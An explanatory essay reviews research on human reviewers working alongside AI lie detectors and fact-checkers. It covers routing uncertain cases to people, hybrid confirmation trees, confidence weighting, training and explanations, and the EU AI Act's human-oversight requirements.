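The curve from the first stage predicted the results of all five tested policies to within 1.6 points. Nearly all the benefit of the best policy came from not having people judge the confident cases. Showing reviewers the probability on the remaining cases added 0.2 points, which could be chance.

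People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were too sure of themselves. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's underrating of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. By contrast, the radiologists in the X-ray study described earlier discounted the AI but did not overrate themselves. Amateurs and professionals may therefore need different remedies.

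People can improve accuracy less when the machine is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, classifies 86.4% of these statements correctly. If people responded to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, the best policy would still send them 13.9% of the statements, but accuracy would rise by less than half a percentage point. Letting them decide every statement with its help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. Some of the remaining errors may not be the model's, since the researchers checked 20 of its apparent mistakes and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

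Routing fails when people have no more information than the machine about its uncertain cases, because V is then never above the line. This seems to have been true in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, where sending the uncertain statements to people would not have helped. Routing also fails when the machine is confident but wrong, because people never see those cases.

### What should people see on the hard cases?

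In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) routed uncertain cases to people and also studied what kind of help those people should get. The cases were 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI rater searched the web for evidence on each sentence and judged it 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed with the majority. When that share was 62% or less, online workers judged the sentence instead, and their majority vote decided.

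| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people on the 280 who saw its evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences it was unsure of. Both were less accurate on those sentences than overall, but the AI's accuracy fell much more.

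The team tried nine kinds of help, and only one reliably improved individual workers' accuracy on the 280 sentences. Showing workers the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no harm on those it had got wrong. When workers also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the AI was right, at up to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided workers where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

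The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may be partly due to practice. The workers who saw the evidence took part later, and people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round still, workers had become much better without any help, and routing to unaided people reached 90.3%. In that round, the evidence made no measurable difference, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. The team also picked the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which it measured the gain, which probably makes the gain from routing look slightly larger than it is.

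Still, the comparison suggests giving reviewers information they can check, without the machine's verdict. This helps only when such information exists, as it does for the date a bridge opened. A web search can rarely show whether a stranger is really going to a wedding on Saturday.

### Should people judge before they see the verdict?

People who see the machine's verdict first rely on it more, whether it is right or wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness testimony. A fictitious AI system gave the right verdict in two cases and the wrong one in the third. About half recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's verdict, and the others did so afterwards.

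| | Judged before seeing the AI's verdict | Judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the case where the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Right in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

Those who had judged first then saw the AI's verdict and could confirm or change their answer. In the case where the AI was wrong, only 43% of them now chose the correct answer, compared with 34% at the same step among people who saw the AI's verdict first. That difference could be due to chance. Few people in either group accepted the AI's error outright (25 of all 150), but another 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as a mistake. Judging first protected people's own judgement, but the protection largely disappeared once they saw the wrong verdict.

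Other experiments give more support to judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who chose before seeing it did better than people who saw it first.

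Whether reviewers should judge before or after seeing the machine's verdict depends on whether they trust the machine too much or too little. People who review a lie detector's output mostly trust it too little. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study, viewers responded less to the algorithm's flag when they saw it after watching the clip. If such reviewers judged first and also made the final decision, they would probably use even less of the detector's information. An early judgement is more useful if the system counts it without letting the reviewer revise it after seeing the machine's verdict.

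### A second person to break ties

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and a machine judge the case independently. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person makes the final judgement, also without seeing the machine's verdict.

Suppose that each person is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 statements:

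| First person and machine | Statements | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 |
| Disagree | 380 | 266 |
| Total | 1,000 | 826 |

The second person is right on 70% of the 380 disputed statements, which is 266. The tree's accuracy is therefore 82.6%, higher than the machine's or either person's. If p is each person's accuracy and q is the machine's, the general formula is

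accuracy = pq + p × [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

The part in square brackets is the share of cases that need a second person. Here it is 38%, so the tree uses an average of 1.38 human judgements per statement. A majority vote among three people, with the third voting only to break a tie, would use an average of 2.42 and be right 78.4% of the time.

The tree works like a majority vote of two people and a machine, so it overrules the machine only when both people would independently disagree with it. In the example, they are right to do so on 98 statements and wrong on 72. Overruling the machine improves accuracy as long as a person's odds of being right are greater than the square root of the machine's odds. A machine that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so people need odds better than 2 to 1, which means being right more than 67% of the time. If the machine is right 90% of the time,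 they need to be right more than 75% of the time. If people only guess, the tree's accuracy is halfway between the machine's and 50%.

These figures are too optimistic for most real tasks, because people and machines tend to find the same cases hard. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed trees from six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The tree was less accurate than the machine alone in all six, even on rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than people. It was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. An organisation that already pays several people to judge each case, as many breast-screening programmes do, has more to gain from the tree than one that could let the machine decide.

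*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the ordinary arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's verdict and decides. It uses ten datasets with about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people. Four datasets cover skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the others cover deepfakes, news headlines, rearrest, fake hotel reviews, and whether reviews of beers and books are positive or negative. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though in four the true difference could be zero. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

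The tree did better because its second person agreed with the AI when it was right more often than people who received the AI's advice did. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the unaided person was wrong. People who received the AI's advice ended up right in 7 of those 21, while the tree's second person was right in 15. In another 13 cases, the AI was wrong and the unaided person was right. Advised people kept their correct answer in about 10 of these, while the second person was right in only 6. Overall, the tree resolved about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, compared with about 17 for advised people.

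The tree is therefore worse at catching the machine's errors, and would be a poor choice if that is the reviewer's purpose. The comparison also slightly favours the tree over advice, because the tree adds an extra person whenever there is a dispute. In both papers, the researchers built the trees from judgements that people had already made for other purposes, whereas a real tiebreaker would know that every case was disputed, unless the organisation mixed in some undisputed ones.

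The second person's skill matters a great deal. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without AI advice, weak performers were 17 points more accurate with a strong performer as tiebreaker than with AI advice, but about a point less accurate with another weak performer as tiebreaker. Hospitals could reserve their senior doctors for disputed cases.

The tree does poorly when people have nothing to add to the AI's judgement. On the fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. By the formula above, a tree would be right about 70% of the time. It still beat ordinary advice, but people who saw the AI's accuracy along with its verdict did 6 percentage points better than the tree.

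Truth bias makes this worse in lie detection, because two trusting people can outvote the detector when it correctly flags a lie. Suppose each reader caught 24% of lies and cleared 78% of honest statements, the rates for Kleinberg and Verschuere's unaided group, and that readers' errors were unrelated to the detector's. A tree would then catch about 33% of lies and clear 81% of honest statements. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be about 57%, better than the 51% under free override but well below the detector's own.

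### Weighting the two scores

A computer can weight each party's judgement by how reliable that party has been, rather than giving each party one vote. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model that learns from cases with known answers how accurate each party is, how well its confidence predicts its accuracy, and how closely the two parties' judgements are related. The model then calculates the most likely answer to a new case.

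The test of the model used 4,800 distorted pictures, which 145 people and five image-recognition programs sorted into 16 categories. On the most distorted pictures, pairs of one person and one program were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their answers, and 74.8% when it also used their confidence ratings and which categories each tended to confuse.

Steyvers and colleagues also worked out when a person paired with a machine should outperform both a pair of people and a pair of machines. The person and the machine must be about equally accurate, and their judgements must not be too closely correlated. In the picture task, the correlation between a person and a machine was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two machines. Even so, the mixed pair did best only within a narrow range of accuracies. With no correlation, that range would have been wider but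 still limited.

A much simpler formula can do the same job. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Written for lie detection, the idea is

log-odds of a lie = a × (person's signed confidence) + b × (machine's signed confidence)

Signed confidence is positive if the judge says "lie" and negative if the judge says "honest". Cases with known answers determine the weights a and b. Suppose a, the person's weight, is 0.5 and b, the machine's weight, is 1.5. If the machine says "lie" with a confidence of 0.8 and the person says "honest" with a confidence of 1, the total is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which means a 67% chance of a lie. A constant added to the formula would correct for a general lean toward "honest".

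Yáñez and colleagues used confidence ratings to combine the judgements of neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2. Each had to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. The models did slightly better than the experts, but adding an expert improved every team of models. Without the confidence ratings, that advantage disappeared. The researchers deliberately chose models that were not the best available, because a person may have nothing to add to a vastly superior machine.

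This method needs labelled cases, which let it avoid the problem in the no-free-lunch theorem but limit where it can be used. A fraud department often never learns whether the claims it paid were honest, and weights fitted to last year's claims may be wrong for this year's. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may also exaggerate their confidence if they know a formula will discount it.

With enough labelled cases, a reviewer who only guesses gets a weight near zero. The system then relies almost entirely on the machine, and the only loss is the reviewer's pay. A slightly skilled reviewer, like those in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, isn't worth much more than one who guesses.

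Weighting may not improve much on routing either. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how well a formula could do using both GPT-4o's probabilities and the participants'. It reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for routing, which doesn't need a human judgement on every statement.

### Powers that work in one direction

An organisation that wants a person to make the final decision can still limit what that person may change. Kleinberg and Verschuere let judges move a score by no more than 10 points. Another option is to limit the direction of changes, so that the reviewer may clear the machine's flags but not add any, or add flags but not clear them.

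A reviewer who can only clear flags suits cases where a false accusation is the worse error, as in a disciplinary hearing, and one who can only add flags suits cases where a missed lie is worse, as with a bomb threat. How much worse that error must be depends on the reviewer's skill and the base rate of lies. The table uses the invented detector from the section on how a human can make a detector worse, which catches 80% of lies and flags 20% of honest statements. As before, the reviewer who can only clear flags upholds 40% of the detector's correct flags and 30% of its false ones. The reviewer who can only add flags does so for 24% of the lies the detector missed and 22% of the honest statements it did not flag.

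| Power | Share of lies | Effect on 1,000 statements | Worth having if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear flags only | 50% | 70 fewer false accusations, 240 more missed lies | A false accusation is at least 3.4 times as bad as a missed lie |
| Clear flags only | 5% | 133 fewer false accusations, 24 more missed lies | A missed lie is less than 5.5 times as bad as a false accusation |
| Add flags only | 50% | 24 more lies caught, 88 more false accusations | A missed lie is at least 3.7 times as bad as a false accusation |
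| Add flags only | 5% | About 2 more lies caught, 167 more false accusations | A missed lie is about 70 times as bad as a false accusation |

Truth bias leads reviewers to clear flags often and seldom add them. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, allowing judges only to add flags would have ruled out about 195 of their 219 reversals. Where missed lies are the main concern, this restriction prevents most of the damage that trusting reviewers can do, but it takes a lot of work because the reviewer has to read everything the machine cleared. A reviewer who may only clear flags has less to read but can't catch lies the detector misses.

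Neither power is useful to a reviewer with no information, because moving the machine's cut-off works better. In the 100-statement example from the first section, lowering the cut-off from 60 to 40 catches six more lies and adds 12 false accusations. A reviewer who flagged half of the cleared statements at random would also catch six more lies on average, but would add 24 false accusations.

The hybrid confirmation tree allows the same trade-off through changes to the machine's cut-off. At one extreme the machine flags every case, whatever its score, so a flag from either person is enough. At the other it flags none, so both people must flag the case. Berger and colleagues suggest leaning toward more flags in cancer screening, where a missed tumour may do more harm than a false alarm, and toward fewer when choosing investments, where backing a bad one is the costlier mistake. Between the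 extremes, how much human agreement each case needs depends on the machine's score, which helps only if the score carries information.

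## Can reviewers learn when to overrule?

Limiting reviewers' powers reduces the damage from bad overrides, but it doesn't teach reviewers when to overrule. An organisation could instead warn them about lies, train them, or give them explanations, confidence scores and feedback. Any of these might change how often reviewers say "deceptive", or improve their ability to tell good verdicts from bad ones. If a remedy only makes reviewers more suspicious, they will miss fewer lies but make more false accusations.

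### Does it help to warn people about lies?

Warnings mostly just make people more suspicious. In 1990, McCornack and Levine studied 107 unmarried couples and reported that, under certain conditions, suspicion made people substantially better at detecting a partner's deception. Levine has since reinterpreted those results. The warnings reduced truth bias without removing it. In a 2011 replication with R. K. Kim, suspicion made people more accurate about lies and less accurate about truths, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

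Bond and DePaulo's averages show why this happens. If a warning removed their judges' entire bias toward answering "true" but didn't make them better at telling lies from truths, they would be right about 54.5% of the time on both. With equal numbers of lies and truths, overall accuracy would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If only 5% of messages were lies, accuracy would fall from about 61% to 54.5%.

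A warning could help more when a reviewer has used the detector's information but is too reluctant to accuse. Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges had discarded that information, so a warning would have left their accuracy close to 50%.

Suspicion might even make people worse than chance. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) asked 93 students to watch eight video clips with their eyes either wide open or narrowed to make them distrustful. Students who narrowed their eyes rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, which Stel and colleagues attribute partly to false beliefs about how liars behave.

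Levine doubts this explanation because popular signs of lying, such as looking away, are unrelated to whether someone is lying. People who rely on them should do about as well as guessing, not get most answers wrong. He points out that some honest people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere, so a small set of speakers can give misleading results. Stel and colleagues' review of earlier research fits his account better than their own experiment does. In that review, they found that suspicion consistently reduces truth bias, and often makes people better at judging lies but worse at judging truths.

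Suspicious reviewers may also check less. In *Examination of the role of dispositional and state suspicion in deceptive ratings*, Takiguchi (2025) let 260 people watch up to five videos before deciding whether a speaker was lying. The more suspicious participants gathered less information. People who were suspicious by nature also thought the speaker looked more deceptive, but they weren't necessarily more likely to decide that the speaker was lying.

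### Does training work better?

Training seems to make people slightly better at telling lies from truths. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies that compared trained and untrained people, and found that training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy rose by 0.42 for lies and by a negligible 0.06 for truths. If training had only made people more suspicious, they would have become worse at judging truths. Training people to focus on what speakers say worked better than giving them feedback or teaching them about body language and tone of voice.

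However, knowing the right signs can't help much if the signs are weak. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people rarely rely on the wrong signs. The signs that make people suspect a lie overlapped substantially with those that accompany lying (correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two analyses). They concluded that it is easier to improve lie detection by making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, for example through better questioning, than by teaching people what to look for. *I Told You So!* also found that people who knew more about verbal signs of lying were modestly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies.

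Another approach is to use only the strongest sign. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in nine studies, mostly using the amount of detail in a statement as the sign. Someone who lived through an event can usually describe it in more detail than someone inventing it.

In two of the studies, people read students' statements about what they had just been doing on campus. Half the students were hiding the mock theft of an exam. Readers who could use any sign they liked did little or no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.53, even though they could earn money for accuracy. Readers who rated only the amount of detail had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.71. These figures come from averaging many readers' ratings of each statement, so a single reader would probably do worse.

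The best result came from live interviews. Four interviewers rated detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored at least 6. They were right about 91% of the 23 honest people and 67% of the 21 liars, or 79% overall. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 0.23 for Bond and DePaulo's judges, so the interviewers were much better at telling lies from truths. The rates also give a criterion of about 0.45, which means the interviewers still leaned toward belief.

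Even a small improvement in reviewers' skill could make a hybrid system more accurate. Suppose training raises a reviewer's unaided accuracy from 50% to 60%, and the reviewer weighs their own judgement equally with the score of a detector that is right 69% of the time. In the noise model from earlier, their combined accuracy would rise from 64% to about 70%, slightly better than the detector alone. This assumes that the reviewer and detector use separate evidence. A detector that counts words may already measure detail, in which case the gain would be smaller.

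### How well has the detail rule held up?

Later experiments support using detail, but give less support to the claim that using one sign is better than using several. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated two of the original comparisons with 549 new participants. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, tested whether misleading body language could make the rule less accurate.

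| Experiment | Accuracy with detail only | Accuracy in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, no fixed cut-off | 58.9% | 54.3%, using four signs |
| Verschuere and colleagues, fixed cut-off | 66.4% | 59.1%, using four signs |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk, no fixed cut-off | 62.4% | 64.2%, using four signs |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk, fixed cut-off | 67.0% | 64.2%, using four signs |
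| Lob and colleagues, first study | 60.9% | 52.6%, unguided |
| Lob and colleagues, neutral eye contact | 83.5% | 57.1%, unguided |
| Lob and colleagues, misleading eye contact | 59.5% | 56.8%, unguided |

In the replication, judging by detail alone beat judging by four signs only when people had a fixed rule for turning their ratings into verdicts, and the evidence for that advantage was weak. Detail was one of the four signs, so the replication doesn't cast doubt on detail as a sign.

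In the last row of the table, truth-tellers tended to look away and liars tended to look at the interviewer. The rule lost nearly all its advantage with these videos, even though participants had instructions to judge by detail alone. Lob and colleagues blame the misleading eye contact, but detail was also a weaker sign in those videos. The original interviewers had rated the truths 6.5 for detail on average and the lies 4.5, compared with 7 and 3 in the neutral videos. Each set had only four truths and four lies, so the particular speakers could have made a large difference.

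The rule can also backfire. *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* reports that 23% of observers who were told to look for detail recognised a lying interviewee, compared with 43% of those who were not. The experiment used only one liar, but any liar who gives enough detail can defeat the rule. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that liars may add details when the stakes are high.

*How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* argues that the amount of detail is not suitable as a practical test. Researchers normally measure it by counting details in a transcript, and a border officer has no time for that. The live interviewers avoided this problem by giving a quick rating, though they knew what kind of story to expect.

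### Do explanations help people spot the machine's errors?

Explanations can make people agree with a machine more often without helping them notice its mistakes. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) reports an early experiment on this question, in which online workers tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Each group had about 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

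| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review alone | 51.1% |
| The machine's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The verdict and shading on the words that mattered most to the machine | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the machine was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| The machine alone | 87.0% |

The shading raised accuracy by more than 10 points, but mostly by making people follow the machine. People who saw it agreed with 78.7% of the verdicts. The machine was right 87% of the time, so if they had chosen which verdicts to follow at random, they would have been right 0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13% = 71.2% of the time, slightly below their actual accuracy. The reported figures imply that they accepted about 79% of the machine's correct verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones.

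Shading random words also increased agreement, though by less. So did telling people that the machine was 50% accurate, which should have given them no reason to follow it. That effect largely disappeared when Lai and Tan added that this meant the machine was correct 5 out of 10 times. More agreement improved accuracy in this experiment because the machine was much more accurate than the people, and it would not have done so if the machine had only been guessing.

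Newer evidence is similar. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, explanations made no measurable difference. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, the AI's evidence helped people more reliably than its reasoning and verdict. An explanation seems most useful when it gives reviewers something they can check. Shaded words show what influenced the machine, but they don't help a reader check whether the guest stayed at the hotel.

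### Can people learn what the machine's confidence means?

A confidence score is useful to a reviewer only if the machine is wrong more often when its confidence is low. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI's advice. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by 20%, while miscalibrated ones improved it by only 2%, a gain that could be zero. People were more likely to accept confident advice even when it was wrong, and miscalibrated low confidence led them to reject correct advice. The participants who rejected confident accusations in Loconte and colleagues' experiment could not have used confidence to tell when the machine was wrong, because the researchers assigned it at random.

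People can also learn to correct a machine that is too confident. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was more common, along with its confidence. They decided whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

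| The AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Shifted too high | 55% | 87% |
| Shifted too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with higher confidence when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People in the standard group got better at telling correct AI answers from wrong ones. The share of correct answers they accepted rose from 72% to 90%, while the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%, so d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.2. A change in general trust would have moved both shares in the same direction.

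Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right:

log-odds of being right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

After each trial, the person adjusts baseline trust and sensitivity according to how wrong the estimate was. In the overconfident group, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. By these averages, people at first expected the AI to be right whenever its confidence was above about 25%. By the end, they expected this only when its confidence was above about 66%, still below the ideal cut-off of 75%.

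Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed to learn had mostly come to ignore the scores instead of interpreting them in reverse.

The main limitation is that participants had no evidence of their own. Bartlett and McCarley's participants, by contrast, could see a real difference between the dots, and they seemed to ignore the strength of the aid's evidence despite feedback after every image. One explanation is that people pay less attention to a machine's score when they have their own impression to rely on, as lie-detection reviewers usually do. Another is that Bartlett and McCarley's aid was wrong only 7% of the time, which gave people few errors to learn from.

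### Who gains most from a machine's advice?

People who know they are bad at a task gain the most from AI help. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate the chance that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. An AI helped 493 of them with half the photographs. Participants knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, and they received no feedback.

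The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. But 68% of the people who had this help would have done better by following the AI every time. Most people working alone were overconfident, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 points.

Caplin and colleagues used the photographs that people judged alone to measure both their ability and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Their estimates imply these gains from the AI for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure:

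| | Confidence matches accuracy well | Confidence matches accuracy poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

More confident people lost more when the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it too often, while less confident people lost more when it was wrong. Low-ability people tended to judge their own ability least accurately, so many of those with the most to gain missed part of the benefit. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI help narrowed the spread in performance across the middle half of the group from 5.8 to 3.9 points, and that perfect self-knowledge would have narrowed it to 2.3.

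The researchers randomly assigned who got the AI's help, but not how well people knew their own ability, so those who judged their ability accurately may have differed from the rest in other ways. Correcting people's confidence might therefore produce a smaller gain than the difference observed. Knowing their own ability also helps reviewers more with deciding how often to defer to the AI than with identifying which of its verdicts are wrong.

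Reviewers of lie detectors also may not always overrate themselves. Loconte and colleagues' participants overrated themselves, but about 40% of Lai and Tan's participants underestimated how many hotel reviews they had judged correctly, and only 18% overestimated it. Telling reviewers their true accuracy could therefore make some of them overrule the machine more often.

### Feedback, payment and a reviewer's own record

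Payment hasn't been enough to make people good at detecting lies. Verschuere and colleagues offered unguided readers financial incentives, and Kleinberg and Verschuere gave judges a bonus for each correct answer, but both groups performed close to chance. Neither experiment compared paid and unpaid people, so payment may have had some effect. Payment can encourage people to read more carefully, but that helps only if the statement contains useful evidence.

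Feedback has mixed results. Hauch and colleagues found that it improved lie detection less than training people to attend to what speakers say. Caplin and colleagues cite an experiment by Haddara and Rahnev in which feedback on a visual task reduced people's bias without improving their discrimination. Feedback worked much better for Li and Steyvers' participants, who had a reliable pattern to find and saw the correct answer immediately. A fraud investigator, by contrast, may wait months to learn whether a claim was false, or may never find out.

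None of the main override experiments tested whether feedback helps people decide when to overrule a lie detector. Their judges read at most ten statements each, so they would have had little chance to learn even with feedback. A proper test would need many more statements, with some reviewers told after each one whether they or the detector had been right.

Those experiments also didn't test the effect of telling reviewers their own hit rate. The most relevant figure would be the share of their overrides that were correct, since a reviewer can be right most of the time just by agreeing with a good detector. Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges, for example, could have learned that only 31% of their overrides were correct. That wouldn't have told them which overrides to keep, but it would have given them a good reason to stop overruling the detector.

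## When is a human reviewer worth having, and how can one check?

An organisation may have good reasons to keep a reviewer who makes its detector less accurate. A false accusation counts the same as a missed lie in an accuracy score, and the score doesn't measure whether anyone will answer for a verdict or listen to the person it affects. But these are reasons to keep a reviewer only if the reviewer reduces the more harmful kind of error, answers for verdicts or listens to the people affected, and an organisation can check much of this from its own records.

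### What can a reviewer add besides accuracy?

The law article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles for people besides correcting a machine's errors. A person may keep a system working when the machine fails, help to justify its decisions, protect the dignity of the people it judges, or take responsibility for the result.

If a detector wrongly accuses the driver in the car accident case of fraud, somebody should be held responsible, but that person needn't have read the driver's statement. A manager who chose the detector and set its cut-off can be responsible for its verdicts without approving each one.

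A hearing is a better reason to involve a person, because it can bring in new information. The driver could produce a garage bill or name a witness, and a detector that reads only the statement would miss both. This supports letting accused people appeal to a person, but it gives little reason to have a reviewer reread the same 50-word statement and judge it again.

Reviewers can also help with statements unlike those the detector learned from. In the earlier invented override example, reviewers reversed 26% of the detector's wrong verdicts and 17% of its right ones. That lowered accuracy because the detector was right 69% of the time. Suppose the detector were right on only 55% of a new kind of claim. At the same rates, the reviewers would correct 116 errors and introduce 96 in every 1,000 claims, raising accuracy to 57%. These reviewers would help whenever the detector's accuracy fell below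 about 60%, as long as the new claims didn't confuse them too.

### Is the safeguard only an appearance?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't perform the oversight they call for. He concluded that the policies therefore create a false sense of security about faulty algorithms. They also let vendors and agencies escape accountability by blaming the human operator when an algorithm does harm.

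A fraud department whose reviewers performed like the judges in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment could truthfully say that a human had checked every accusation. Its final verdicts would still be no better than chance, so dismissing accusations at random would protect honest claimants just as well.

Working conditions can make review even less useful. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his comment that the people who review Gmail account bans have many cases and little time. In Catalonia, officials who use RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. At that rate, their review can't raise or lower its accuracy by more than 3.2 percentage points. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Officials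 who don't know that figure can't judge how much weight to give a high-risk rating, though the rating can be reasonable even if most of the prisoners who receive it never reoffend.

A reviewer can explain a decision or hear an appeal without being more accurate than the machine, which is one answer to Green. But an explanation isn't worth much if the reviewer can't tell a good verdict from a bad one. Crootof and colleagues offer another answer. They want lawmakers to stop adding a human carelessly and to regulate the human and the machine as one system, starting by deciding what the human is for.

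Green wants institutions to do the overseeing. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case democratically, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. Both proposals require someone to find out what the reviewers achieve.

### What does EU law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's published text, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article doesn't require evidence that reviewers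 make better decisions than the machine.

The rules will cover some lie detectors. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page lists systems that judge the credibility of a suspect's answers from facial expressions or eye movements, and systems that help police assess whether a witness is reliable. The Commission also counts polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk when border guards use them. Software that transcribes police interviews and marks changes in tone, without drawing conclusions about truthfulness, is outside the lie-detection category.

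Article 14 does not yet apply in December 2026. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with staggered start dates for its obligations, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date for this one. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include lie detection by police and border guards, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

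For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This adds a second reviewer to the requirement for agreement discussed earlier. The reviewers only check matches the system has found, so they can't find a person it missed. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for policing, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

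### Do the rules cover wrongly dismissed warnings?

Article 14 names automation bias but not the opposite error, in which a reviewer dismisses a correct warning. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) takes the Act's term to mean too much trust in AI output. Article 14's requirement to help overseers interpret output correctly could also cover too little trust.

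Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They warn that measures against it could lead people to give AI output too little weight, and that providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage this. Lawmakers may have accepted that risk deliberately, preferring human mistakes to control by machines. Those mistakes would then harm the organisations that use the systems and the people whose cases they decide.

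A warning about automation bias makes sense for people reviewing a chatbot's answers, since Shaw and Nave's participants followed four in five of the wrong ones. It would be poor advice for Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges, who already ignored the detector almost completely. Instructions that suit both kinds of reviewer would have to include how often the machine is right and how often reviewers are right when they override it.

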